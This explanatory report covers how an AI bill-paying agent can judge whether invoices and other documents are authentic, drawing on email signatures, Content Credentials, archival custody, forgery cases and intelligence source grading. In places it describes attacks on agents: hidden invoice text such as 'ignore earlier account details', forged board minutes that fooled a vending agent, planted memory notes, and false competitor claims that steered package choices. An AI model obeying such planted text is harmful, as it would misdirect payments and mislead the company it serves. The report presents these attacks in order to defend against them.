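An agent can look for that mismatch, although blind copies and ordinary forwarding produce it too. It can also compare the "From" and "Reply-To" addresses. In the email described in IRONSCALES's *The PayPal Invoice That Passed Every Check Because PayPal Actually Sent It*, every link led to PayPal, but replies would have gone to an unrelated domain. The last three companies sell email security or training, so they have a reason to stress the danger. However, the DKIM standard already listed replayed messages as a risk in 2011.

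A proposed successor to DKIM would make replays easier to detect. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that each server sign the sender and recipient addresses it used and a record of any changes it made. If the signed recipient is the scammer but the message arrives at the victim, the addresses don't match. The proposal was still a draft on 1 November 2026, and it would not stop a criminal who writes from the supplier's own account.

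### Content Credentials

Photographs of receipts or damaged goods may come with Content Credentials, which are signed records of which device or program made an image and how it was edited. The format comes from an industry group called C2PA. Some image generators also add these records. A valid record that names an image generator is strong evidence that a supposed photograph of a receipt is not genuine.

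A valid record from a camera can show that the camera took a picture, but not that the thing photographed is genuine. If somebody prints a forged receipt and photographs it, the photo will still have a valid record.

Cameras can also sign pictures they did not take. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced a service that added Content Credentials to photographs from its Z6III camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to bypass it within about a week. The camera could combine two exposures into one picture and accepted a file from the memory card as the first. Horshack supplied an image from a camera without the service, took the second exposure with the lens cap on, and got a signed picture of the first image. The picture passed the online checker of the Content Authenticity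 Initiative, which promotes the format.

Horshack later used the same method to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would revoke every certificate issued since the launch. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the false pictures still passed validation because the available tools did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack forced the check, the pictures failed. Developers should therefore make sure that an agent's validation tool checks for revocation and reports when it can't.

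Revocation also removed the proof of origin from genuine photographs that early customers had taken, so a revoked certificate makes the record worthless without showing that the picture is false. A missing record is even weaker evidence of forgery, because screenshots and many file conversions remove Content Credentials and most cameras never add them.

### Verifiable credentials

The three forms above attach a signature to a file or a message. A verifiable credential is a set of signed statements that software can read, for example that a person holds a particular degree. The holder keeps the credential, often in an app, and presents it when asked. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, publishes the main specification.

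To check a signed credential, the agent looks up the issuer's public key, verifies the signature and the dates, and checks whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. If it matters who is presenting it, the agent also sends the presenter a random number to sign. A valid signature shows that the presenter controls the key named in the credential. The agent should not rely on a credential that fails a check, but a failure doesn't prove forgery, because the credential may have expired or the agent's software may not support its format. A missing credential is almost no evidence against a document, because most organisations don't issue them.

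Verifiable credentials could help with the invoice in the running example because someone other than the supplier can issue them. The supplier's bank, for instance, could issue one stating that the new account belongs to the supplier. A criminal with access to the supplier's mailbox could not produce such a credential for an account in somebody else's name. The agent would have to get the bank's key independently, since a criminal could also invent a bank.

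Electronic passports and many identity cards also carry signed data on a chip. But Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, note that reading the chip requires special equipment and doesn't suit many remote checks. An agent that receives only a photograph of the card can't check the signed data on the chip.

### When there is no signature

There are few good figures on how many issuers sign their documents. El Jakani and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that most certificates exchanged today are unsigned. But Mladenov and colleagues reported in 2019 that Austrian authorities sign every document, and that companies including Amazon, Decathlon and the car-rental firm Sixt issue signed invoices.

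Rohlmann and colleagues cite Adobe figures for 2018, when people opened 250 billion PDFs in Adobe's programs and 8 billion of them, or about 3%, were signed. That share is uncertain because papers by overlapping teams give the same 8 billion for 2017, 2018 and 2019, and two of them describe it as a count of signatures or transactions that included simple electronic signatures. The 3% also covers PDFs of every kind, so the share for invoices could be quite different.

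The meaning of a missing signature depends on how often the issuer signs. Let *q* be the share of the supplier's genuine invoices with a valid signature, and let *k* be the share of forged ones that come from somebody with access to its signing system. If that person's forgeries are signed as often as genuine invoices, and no other forger can sign, the likelihood ratios are:

missing signature: (1 − *kq*) / (1 − *q*)

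valid signature: *kq* / *q* = *k*

If one forgery in ten comes from somebody with access (*k* = 0.1), the results are:

| Share of genuine invoices with a signature | Likelihood ratio if it is missing | Likelihood ratio if it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 90 | 0.1 |

A missing signature is a strong warning of forgery when the supplier nearly always signs, but it barely changes the odds when the supplier rarely does. An agent that flagged every unsigned invoice would mostly flag genuine ones. The agent should record which suppliers sign and with which certificates. When an expected signature is missing, it should first check whether a colleague has scanned or converted the file, which removes the signature, and ask for the original.

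If a company's contracts require suppliers to sign their invoices, *q* rises and a missing signature becomes more informative. The value of a valid signature would still depend on *k*, and so on how well the supplier protects its signing system.

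## Tracing how the document reached the agent

When an invoice is unsigned, matches the supplier's habits and contains no mistakes, the agent can still ask how it arrived and who could have changed it on the way. A forger controls every word of the invoice but usually has much less control over the systems that receive and file it. Archivists therefore treat custody, the sequence of people and systems that held a document, as separate evidence of authenticity.

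### Why archivists rely on custody

Hilary Jenkinson worked at Britain's Public Record Office from 1906 to 1954 and wrote an influential manual for archivists. He held that a record's authenticity depends on continuous custody by the office that created it and that office's legitimate successors. According to the Society of American Archivists, he reasoned that an office has an interest in keeping its own records free from tampering.

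Related records also make each record harder to forge. Duranti and MacNeil, in *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records*, use the term "archival bond" for the relationship between a record and the others from the same activity. An order for goods may answer a quotation, precede a delivery note and match an entry in a ledger. Anyone who adds a false order to the file has to make it agree with all of these, some of which may be in another office.

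A paper record's position in the file shows its bond with the other records. *The impact of digital technology on archival science* (Duranti, 2001) explains that in a digital system a classification code has to do this. When Jenkinson's office rebound old volumes, he insisted that staff keep the labels, filing strings and sewings (Eastwood, 2004, *Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes*). Such traces can help show whether a sheet was always part of the volume.

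The bond also affects what a document means. *Research Issues in Archival Bond* (Duranti and Guercio, 1997) points out that identical documents become distinct records once they have different places among other records. A copy of an invoice in the payments file is a claim for money, while a copy in a fraud investigator's file may be an exhibit. An agent that searches every company folder and reads only the text will treat the two alike.

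Duranti's *Archives as a Place* cites the German jurist Ahasver Fritsch, who in 1664 set four conditions for an archived document to count as authentic. The archive had to belong to a sovereign authority, a public officer had to deposit the documents, they had to be placed among authentic ones, and that association had to be permanent. Duranti adds that fixing each document's place among the rest makes later tampering easy to identify.

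Jenkinson's standard is difficult to meet. The Society of American Archivists notes that Theodore Schellenberg rejected continuous custody as unworkable for the National Archives of the United States, though he still considered custody essential once records had entered the archive. The argument from interest also fails when an employee gains by altering the employer's records. And custody can't make a record true. *Authenticating and evaluating evidence* argues that archives can pass every possible test of authenticity and still be full of half-truths.

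### When to presume a digital record authentic

Digital records make custody harder to judge because software converts or moves them whenever somebody stores, sends or opens them. InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) therefore asks how the creator managed the records. It lists eight requirements, which translate fairly directly to the store of documents that an agent reads:

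| Requirement | What it means for a company's invoices |
|---|---|
| Identifying details linked to each record | Sender, recipient, dates, related order and attachments |
| Access privileges | Only certain people can add, change or delete files |
| Protection against loss and corruption | Backups and a log of changes |
| Protection through changes of technology | Invoices survive a move to new software unaltered |
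| Established forms | Each procedure has its own expected documents |
| Rules for authentication | The company has decided who certifies what, and how |
| An authoritative copy | Staff know which of several copies is the official one |
| Rules for transfer | The identifying details move with the files |

The more of these requirements a company meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. If the presumption is weak, somebody has to verify the record itself, for example by comparing it with a backup, a copy held elsewhere or a register of incoming mail. An archive that wants to certify its own copies must meet every requirement on a second list, which includes unbroken custody.

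The company's custody of an invoice from outside begins when its mail server receives the message. Good records after that point can show that the file is the one that arrived, but not that the supplier sent it.

The agent can learn more from the archival bond. If a supplier has changed banks, the company's own procedure should leave records of a request, a check and an approval. If an invoice gives a new account number but these records are missing, it doesn't belong to any completed change of account. Its link to a genuine purchase order doesn't make up for the missing records, because the order belongs to a different transaction.

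### John Drewe and the art archives

John Drewe got past checks on custody by adding false documents to real archives. Over about ten years from the mid-1980s, he sold paintings by an accomplice, John Myatt, as works by Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists. He commissioned more than 200, according to the V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact*. Beth Houghton was head of the Tate's library and archive, one of the collections that Drewe used. She writes in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (2003) that the paintings were not good forgeries. Myatt used household paint, and buyers were deceived mainly by the paperwork.

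In the simplest version, Drewe asked an archive for a photocopy of a dealer's old letterhead. He typed the details of an invented sale on an old typewriter, pasted them onto the letterhead, added an image of the archive's stamp and photocopied the result. To a buyer, it looked like a copy of a document in a national collection.

Drewe later put forgeries into the collections themselves. He inserted a photograph of a fake Giacometti into an album of works that the Hanover Gallery had handled in the 1950s. He also replaced at least three exhibition catalogues in the Tate Library and the National Art Library with forged ones that included the fakes. According to the V&A, one of the genuine catalogues he took came from a volume of a gallery's catalogues.

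Drewe had given the Tate Archive £20,000 for cataloguing, and Houghton thinks he did so partly to gain special status. In the reading room, a member of staff sat a few feet from at most five researchers. But libraries mostly guard against theft, and staff were not looking for readers who added material.

One Nicholson expert correctly doubted a painting, but after seeing the false provenance papers, he decided he must be mistaken.

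People exposed Drewe by checking his documents against their supposed source. When the Tate's archivist was asked to confirm that documents shown to dealers were copies of originals in the archive, she couldn't find the originals. At first, misfiling or theft seemed the most likely explanation, but then she began to suspect that the originals had never existed. Meanwhile, the Giacometti Foundation had noticed that dubious works were arriving with dubious documents. According to The Independent, a dealer's visit to the Tate to check a Nicholson watercolour bought for £18,000 may have started the police inquiry. Drewe was sentenced to six years in prison in 1999.

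Asking for the original is a useful check on a loose photocopy, but it would not have exposed the catalogues Drewe planted, because anyone who went to the shelf would have found them. A reader would have had to compare them with copies from a library Drewe had not visited. An agent has the same problem if it checks an invoice against a shared folder that the forger can also access.

### The forged Himmler papers

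The UK National Archives later discovered forgeries in its own files. Its *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* records 29, all cited in books by the writer Martin Allen. Some appeared to show that Britain had assassinated the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler in 1945. A historian who followed one of these citations would have found the forged document in the file that the book cited.

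In October 2004, a historian of the Second World War wrote to the archive with doubts about the documents. Staff made a limited examination and reached no firm conclusion. The following June, Ben Fenton of the *Daily Telegraph* raised similar doubts, and the newspaper paid for laboratory tests on five documents. According to the Taipei Times (2005), the examiner, Audrey Giles, found that a modern laser printer had produced letterheads on correspondence dated 1945, and that the ink signatures had pencil tracings under them.

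The investigation then widened. The 29 documents were in 12 separate files, as History News Network's *Martin Allen* reports, but the forger had typed them all on four typewriters, according to The Irish Times' *Writer based books on forged national archive files*. Papers from supposedly unrelated offices that were typed on the same few machines probably have a common origin, which is hard to detect from a single memo. The National Archives also judged six documents to be likely forgeries without testing them, because their formatting, dating and style resembled those of proven forgeries.

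Allen told the newspaper that somebody had set him up. In 2006 the Crown Prosecution Service decided not to prosecute. The archive moved the forgeries to a separate series and noted which file each had come from. A company should do the same with a forged invoice, since deleting it would destroy evidence and leaving it in place could mislead the next reader.

In both cases, a list of every item in each file could have exposed the added papers if it had been made before readers had access and stored out of their reach. Making such lists for millions of paper files would be expensive, but software can inexpensively record the arrival time of every incoming message and a hash of each attachment. If the supplier's folder then contains an invoice with no matching arrival record, somebody put it there by another route.

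### A record of origin for every passage

A language model works from a single body of text called its context. A bill-paying agent's context may contain the user's request, an email, text extracted from an invoice, a database entry and a note from an earlier task. The software around the model should record where each passage came from as it enters, and keep that record where nothing in the passage can change it. If the invoice contains the words "Source: company finance system", they are just more text from the invoice.

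Archivists reached a similar design in the 1990s. Duranti and MacNeil describe a "record profile", a form that the system creates when somebody sends or closes a record. The system fills in most of the fields itself from the message header, the place where the person made or received the record, and that person's access rights. For an agent, such a record might contain the following:

| Where the passage came from | What the software can record | What can still be wrong |
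|---|---|---|
| User | Account, session and time | Somebody else is using the account |
| Mailbox | Message identifier, sending domain, attachment hash | A criminal controls the sender's mailbox |
| Website | Address, time and a saved copy | The forger published the page |
| Tool or database | Query, result, and who last changed the entry | Somebody entered false details |
| Agent's memory | Which task wrote the note, and from what source | The note is forged, or rests on a forged document |

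A record of origin doesn't show how often a source has been right in the past, which needs a separate rating.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and distinguishes records by how they came to exist. The software can log some facts directly, such as that the agent opened an attachment. Other facts have to be inferred later. Showing that an invoice caused a payment, for instance, may require running the task again without the invoice. The agent's own statements are the weakest records, since a model can cite a purchase order it did not use.

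The survey also distinguishes information that influenced an agent's action from information that supports it. For example, a log might prove that the agent took an account number from page one of the invoice, which would explain why the money went there without justifying the payment.

Wang and colleagues find three gaps. Few systems combine detailed records of origin with several uses, such as checking claims, auditing and undoing mistakes. None of the benchmarks they catalogue tests the complete chain from source to action. The descriptions of the systems they review contain no mention of signed logs or ways to detect later changes, so a log is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. They found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems that do better.

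A log can make changes detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. The hashes are a mathematical form of archival bond, because altering one entry breaks its link to the next. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that this person can't change.

An agent's memory needs the same protection as its mailbox. An attacker who can write to the memory can plant a false record of the agent's earlier reasoning, such as a note that it has already checked a supplier's new bank details. Further notes that refer to the first can make the conclusion look well supported. The agent may trust these notes more than a stranger's email because they appear to be its own.

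An agent can write a note in good faith and still leave out where a claim came from. Suppose it reads a forged invoice on Monday and saves "Supplier has moved to a new bank". When it finds the note on Friday, the note doesn't mention the invoice. The software should attach the original source to the note, so that the agent still treats the claim as coming from an unverified invoice.

### Evidence and instructions

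Good custody may justify treating a document as authentic evidence, but whether to obey it is a separate question. Diplomatics makes a related distinction between dispositive records, which bring an act into existence, and probative records, which prove an act that was already complete. Duranti and MacNeil give an electronic record that admits a patient to hospital as an example of the first and a list of registered voters as an example of the second.

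In the bill-paying company, an authorised employee's approval in the supplier file is dispositive, because it makes the new account the one the company pays. A letter about the change is at most evidence of what the supplier wants, even if it reads "You are hereby instructed to update your records". Its wording can't turn it into an approval. The forged board minutes that fooled the vending agent Claudius were harder to classify, because they had the form of a document that suspends somebody's powers.

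The distinction in diplomatics concerns a document's legal effect, which does not map perfectly onto what software should obey. An authentic court order may bind the company without giving the agent permission to move money. The operator has to decide which sources can instruct the agent, usually the operator itself and certain users. The agent should then treat everything inside an invoice, web page or search result as material to examine. If an invoice contains hidden text such as "ignore earlier account details", the agent should report the text as a reason for suspicion and not act on it.

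A document's claims about its own reliability deserve no extra weight. Duranti and Guercio note that courts do not admit something made solely to serve as evidence, unless the law requires it. A forger can easily add a line such as "Your finance team has verified these details", so the agent should look for the finance team's own record of the check.

### Do models respect the label?

Recording a passage's origin helps only if the agent uses that information. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, using 450 tasks in which the agent had to choose its next action. They added one statement to the prompt and changed only its label, from a trusted current source to an untrusted external one. In one task, the right action was to exchange a customer's items. A statement supporting that action said the customer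 had asked for an exchange, while the competing statement was "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items".

The researchers used five openly available models and examined the choice of tool and two of its settings separately. Changing the label changed the result in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and in 1.7% of cases with a supporting one.

These changes were mostly improvements. When the label on a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of results went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The models therefore gave some weight to the label, as they should. The error rates show that they did not give it enough:

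| Statement added to the prompt | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Competing, labelled untrusted | 9.5% |
| Competing, labelled trusted | 12.2% |

The models' error rate was 2.8 percentage points higher with the untrusted statement than without it, even though the prompt contained a rule about which sources had authority. An ideal agent's error rate would not rise. When the researchers removed the rule, the error rate with the untrusted statement rose to 14.9%. The rule's effect varied widely. It cut one Mistral model's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not help a DeepSeek model.

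The 5.4% does not measure the share of agents a forger could fool. The researchers wrote or adapted the tasks to put conflicting sources side by side, and such conflicts may be much rarer in ordinary work. They tested fairly small or old models, and the rate of changed results ranged from 0.8% to 15.0% across models. The labels were only words in the prompt, so the test does not show how an agent responds when the software tracks real mailboxes and databases.

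A more worrying part of the audit for the bill-paying agent removed one piece of valid evidence at a time and looked for cases in which an unauthorised statement took its place. In one task, the user had authorised two bags, but an outdated preference listed four. A small Qwen model answered two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it answered four, and when they also removed the old preference, it answered two again. They found this pattern in 2.4% of comparisons. Similarly, an agent might correctly ignore the account number on an invoice for months, then use it on the day the supplier database fails to respond, so it should stop when the authorised source is missing.

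### Who may make which claim

Clearer labels may not solve the problem. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested agents that choose between software packages. In each of 72 pairs, one package's description included a false claim about its competitor, for instance that its developers had stopped updating it. The agent chose the package whose description contained the false claim all 72 times. When the researchers presented each description as a statement by its publisher, the agent repeated the attribution and still chose that package every time. A valid digital signature reduced the total only to 69, and in half the replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

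Across 13 other agents, the false claim succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, but the rate ranged from zero to almost 100% depending on the model.

Louck and colleagues propose checking "standing", which means whether the speaker is entitled to make a claim about that subject. For example, a publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's package abandoned. Software can check this without knowing whether the claim is true, because the package registry records who owns each package. Removing the sentences that failed this check cut the success rate on the 13 agents to 10.3%.

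The same check would reject an invoice's claim that the customer's finance director has approved a payment, because a supplier has no authority to say so. But it would accept the new account number if the invoice came from the supplier's mailbox, because a supplier is entitled to state its own bank details. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch false claims that speakers make about themselves.

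A stricter rule can limit what each source may supply. PACT, one of the defences that Louck and colleagues review, lets a web page provide the body of an email but never the recipient. Similarly, a payment agent could take the amount and invoice number from the invoice, but the account number only from the company's supplier file. Code outside the model should enforce the rule so that nothing written in the invoice can override it.

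The supplier file then becomes the obvious target. The paper on AUTHGRAPH, another defence in the review, concedes that its check passes if an attacker corrupts the trusted tool's data, because the value still comes from the expected place. Drewe's catalogues would have passed for the same reason. The company should therefore record every change to the supplier file, including who made it and on what evidence. Before paying, the agent should read that history and hold the payment if the only evidence for a new account is the invoice requesting payment.

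## Grading the source and the information

A record of origin shows the agent that a claim came from a particular supplier, colleague or website, but not how far to believe that party. For this, intelligence services use the grading system that began in British naval intelligence. They call it the Admiralty Code, and NATO still uses a version. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its content. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the labels that the US Army used:

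| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter is based mainly on how often the source's reports have turned out to be true. The number reflects how probable this particular statement is, given everything else the reader knows. In the code, "reliability" therefore describes a source, whereas Duranti uses the word for a quality of a record.

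F and 6 mean that the reader has no basis for a judgement. They are not the lowest grades. For example, a stranger gets an F, while a known liar gets an E.

Under the code, analysts grade the source and the information separately because honest sources make mistakes and liars often tell the truth. Keeping the grades independent also prevents double counting. Suppose an analyst gives a report a 2 only because it came from a B source. A colleague who sees "B2" will count two reasons to believe the report, although the source's record is the only one.

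### Three documents on one morning

Suppose the bill-paying agent receives the invoice with the new bank account, a delivery notice from a courier whose notices are often wrong, and a report on the supplier from a credit agency with a good record. If each document really came from the party named on it, the agent might grade them like this:

| Statement | Grade | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
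| Invoice: the company owes £4,800 | B1 | The purchase order and the warehouse's count agree |
| Invoice: the supplier has a new account | B6 | The company knows nothing else about a change of bank |
| Courier's notice: the goods arrived on Monday | D1 | The warehouse logged them on Monday |
| Credit report: the supplier closed down last year | B5 | The supplier delivered goods on Monday |

The invoice needs two grades because its amount is well supported and its account number is not. A single grade would make the account number seem more reliable than it is. The agent can rely on the courier's date despite the courier's poor record. It should question the credit report despite the agency's good record, because the agency may have confused two companies with similar names.

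### How people use the code

Samet tested 37 US Army captains who had almost finished a course for intelligence officers. In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had erased one of a report's two grades, and they estimated the probability of each possible missing grade from the other. Ten captains treated the remaining grade as no help. The other 27 expected the grades to match, so they thought a report from a C source would most probably have a 3 for its information.

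The 27 captains had some reason to treat the scales as related, although the Army's manual told officers to treat them as independent. If past accuracy helps predict future accuracy, sources with better records should send true reports more often. So even an analyst who judges the source and the information from different evidence may find that the grades tend to agree.

Samet also describes an earlier Army field exercise that gives better evidence of a problem. Fewer than half of the reports in it had grades. Of the grades officers assigned, 87% were matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. Readers learn very little from a grade that about three-quarters of the graded reports share. Irwin and Mandel, who study methods of intelligence analysis, suggested in 2019 that B2 is popular because it is an "accountability sweet spot" that presents the report as useful without making the analyst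 look overconfident.

The captains also disagreed about what the labels meant. Samet asked for the probability that a report was true if all they knew was its letter. For "fairly reliable", the answers ranged from 40% to 80%. One captain gave "not usually reliable" as much as 70%, while another gave "completely reliable" only about 65%. When the captains saw both grades, the number influenced them more than the letter:

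| Grade | Average probability that the report is true |
|---|---|
| A1 | 96% |
| E1 | 75% |
| A5 | 38% |
| E5 | 14% |

The more recent *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) found that how much weight people give the letter and the number depends on the question. It showed 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people without that expertise grades such as A5 or E1, with no report attached. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 information as more trustworthy. Both questions concerned the information, but the word "trustworthy" apparently made people think of the source. The non-experts also found A5 more trustworthy, but showed no clear difference on accuracy. A developer who asks a language model to rate how "trustworthy" a claim is may similarly get a rating of the source's name.

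Participants answered most of the questions twice, so the researchers could measure how consistent their judgements were. Answers were most consistent when the two grades differed moderately, as in A3, and less consistent when they clashed or matched completely. An earlier study had found the most consistent answers for matching grades, but Kelly and colleagues attribute this to the way that study scored errors. Neither pattern seems reliable enough to use. The similarity between analysts and non-experts may be more useful. The two groups behaved alike in most respects, so experience in intelligence work did not clearly change how people read the grades.

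### Labels or probabilities

Irwin and Mandel argue that codes like this one hide subjective judgement behind an official-looking label. They want analysts to state a numerical probability that the information is accurate. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of the code, takes up several of their objections, including that "usually reliable" has no fixed meaning and that a source's reliability can change with the subject and the circumstances. The code allows each source only one letter, even though a supplier may be nearly always right about what it shipped and often wrong about when the next delivery will come.

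An adversary can also exploit a good record. *From Unreliable Sources* describes how an enemy might feed analysts many true but trivial reports and then one damaging lie. A dishonest supplier could similarly send a series of small, correct invoices before a large false one.

The code also has no rule for combining its two grades, so it doesn't show how to choose between a B3 report and a C2 report. *From Unreliable Sources* maps the grades onto Bayes' rule. The number corresponds to the claim's probability before the report arrived, and the letter corresponds to how strongly a report from this source counts as evidence. The reader then multiplies the two, as in the rule for the odds of forgery.

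In *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, Johnson (1974) asked 22 soldiers to weigh two possible explanations intuitively in a series of problems, using reports from sources of known reliability. The soldiers were usually too cautious, but they gave too much weight to the least reliable sources. They seemed to judge how much a report would count if it were true, then reduce that in proportion to the source's reliability.

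An invented example shows why this goes wrong. Suppose a fact holds in 90% of cases under one explanation and in 10% under another. If the agent knew the fact for certain, it would favour the first explanation by 9 to 1. But the agent has it only from a source that is right 60% of the time:

probability of the report under the first explanation = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

probability of the report under the second explanation = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42

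likelihood ratio = 0.58 / 0.42 = 1.4

Multiplying the 9 by 0.6 gives 5.4, which is almost four times too high. A source that does only slightly better than a coin toss should barely change the agent's belief.

There is still a good case for a coarse, shared scale. Samet's captains disagreed about probabilities but largely agreed about order. When Samet ranked the 25 combinations from A1 to E5 by each captain's probabilities, the correlation between two captains' rankings averaged 0.89, where 1 means identical. Readers often need to know only which of two reports deserves more weight, and the code conveys that quickly, even between services that speak different languages.

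F and 6 also mark cases where there is too little evidence to judge, whereas a bare "50%" could mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there isn't any. A precise probability may be a guess, since few sources have sent enough checkable reports on one subject to give a meaningful success rate.

Eighteen of the captains wanted a single replacement scale to use both words and numbers, 11 wanted numbers alone and 8 wanted words alone. An agent can provide both with little extra work. It can store the letter, the number, a probability and the reasons for each, and show a busy human only the letter and number.

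### Curveball

The US government failed badly to grade a source properly in the case of an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. *Case Study*, the presidential commission's chapter on Iraq, gives a detailed account. Curveball claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him. These reports became the main basis for the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate's judgement that Iraq had such facilities. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of the facilities, and in May 2004 the CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports as fabrications.

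American officials had almost no access to Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, passed on the results, and told the Americans that he would refuse to speak to them. The Defense Department's service regarded itself as a "conduit" and did not try to vet him, which it thought was the analysts' job. But analysts can only test whether a story is consistent and technically plausible, so someone closer to the source has to find out whether he was in a position to know.

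Warnings began early:

- In May 2000, an American officer met Curveball to look for medical signs of exposure to a biological agent. The foreign service had said that Curveball spoke no English. The officer found that he spoke it very well, and that he seemed to have a hangover.
- In 2001, two foreign services noted that images of one site showed a wall across the route that the mobile units supposedly took. American analysts set this aside or suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
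- In April 2002, a foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true, but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator.
- In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator and had had a nervous breakdown.

The CIA did not share its early operational messages about Curveball's behaviour with analysts at other agencies. The division chief passed on the last warning but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed other sources supported the story. In a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer argued that nobody should rely on Curveball, while an analyst defended his reports as detailed and technically accurate. The memo summarising the meeting played down the doubts. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003 without hearing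 about any of this.

The Estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence community "deemed credible". This apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take it as a judgement of the man. The Admiralty Code grades the two separately, with a number for the information and a letter for the source. Under NATO's later wording, a source without a record gets an F. Curveball had no record despite his 100 reports, because nobody had shown that his central claims were true.

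A second case shows that a report can be used even after its source has been discredited. In May 2002, the Defense Department's service announced that a man connected with an Iraqi exile group was a fabricator, but it did not recall the report he had supplied. By July the report was back in use, and both the Estimate and Powell's speech drew on it.

An agent's software can prevent this by keeping each source's grade in one record and linking every stored claim to that record. If the company learns in April that criminals have controlled a supplier's mailbox since 3 March, changing that record should immediately downgrade everything the agent noted from the supplier's emails after that date, whereas grades copied into the text of each note would stay the same.

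### Which sources language models believe

A model that reads two conflicting documents will also favour one source over the other, even if nobody has graded them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured these preferences in 13 openly available models. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented subjects, such as people, buildings and products. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible.

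The researchers first asked each model, without naming any source, which of two tables was right. Then they attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They presented every pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

Every model preferred a table with a source to one without a source. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. When the researchers allowed the answer "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct.

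A model's stated preference between sources does not reliably predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible in 15 contrasts, which gave 195 combinations of model and contrast. In 139 of these, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's preference in practice but was stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way.

Repetition overturned the ranking. The researchers gave the models one table from a government agency and two identical copies of a conflicting table from a single social media user. Every model now favoured the social media user, and the probabilities moved by about 30 percentage points on average. When the copies came from two different users, the shift was 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government.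 The repeated text mattered far more than the number of people behind it. (Deciding when two sources really are independent is a separate problem.)

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

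These models are small or old by today's standards and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so current models may do better. But repeated text is common in an agent's work, because email replies quote earlier messages and a search can return the same passage from several folders. If a criminal's new account number appears once in an invoice and four more times in quoted replies, the agent's software should reduce these to one statement with one source before the model reads them. It should also list where the copies appeared, since a real second source could be among them.

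### Who wrote it comes first

The government agencies in the experiment were all fictional, so the models had no evidence that any of them were accurate, yet the models still gave weight to official-sounding names. That may be a reasonable guess when a model is forced to choose between invented sources, but in ordinary work it helps forgers, because anyone can type a name at the top of a document. A criminal also gains more by using the name of a supplier with a better reputation.

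An agent may trust new sources too little. An honest firm that started trading last month has no record, few followers and no newspaper coverage. Its grade is F (reliability cannot be judged), but a model that favours popular sources may treat it more like an E (unreliable). The agent should look for other support for the firm's statements and not count its obscurity against it.

Schuster and colleagues think that models learn human judgements of credibility from their training text. That text contains a lot about famous institutions and almost nothing about how often a particular packaging firm sends correct invoices. The company should therefore keep its own record of what each supplier stated and whether it was correct, divided by subject. Two hundred correct invoice totals would justify a B for amounts, but they are weak evidence about changes of bank account, because the supplier may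 have announced only one before.

Even an excellent record applies only to documents that the supplier wrote. Since a forger's account number will be wrong, the calculation for the invoice is short:

probability that the account is right = probability that the supplier wrote the invoice × the supplier's reliability about its own account

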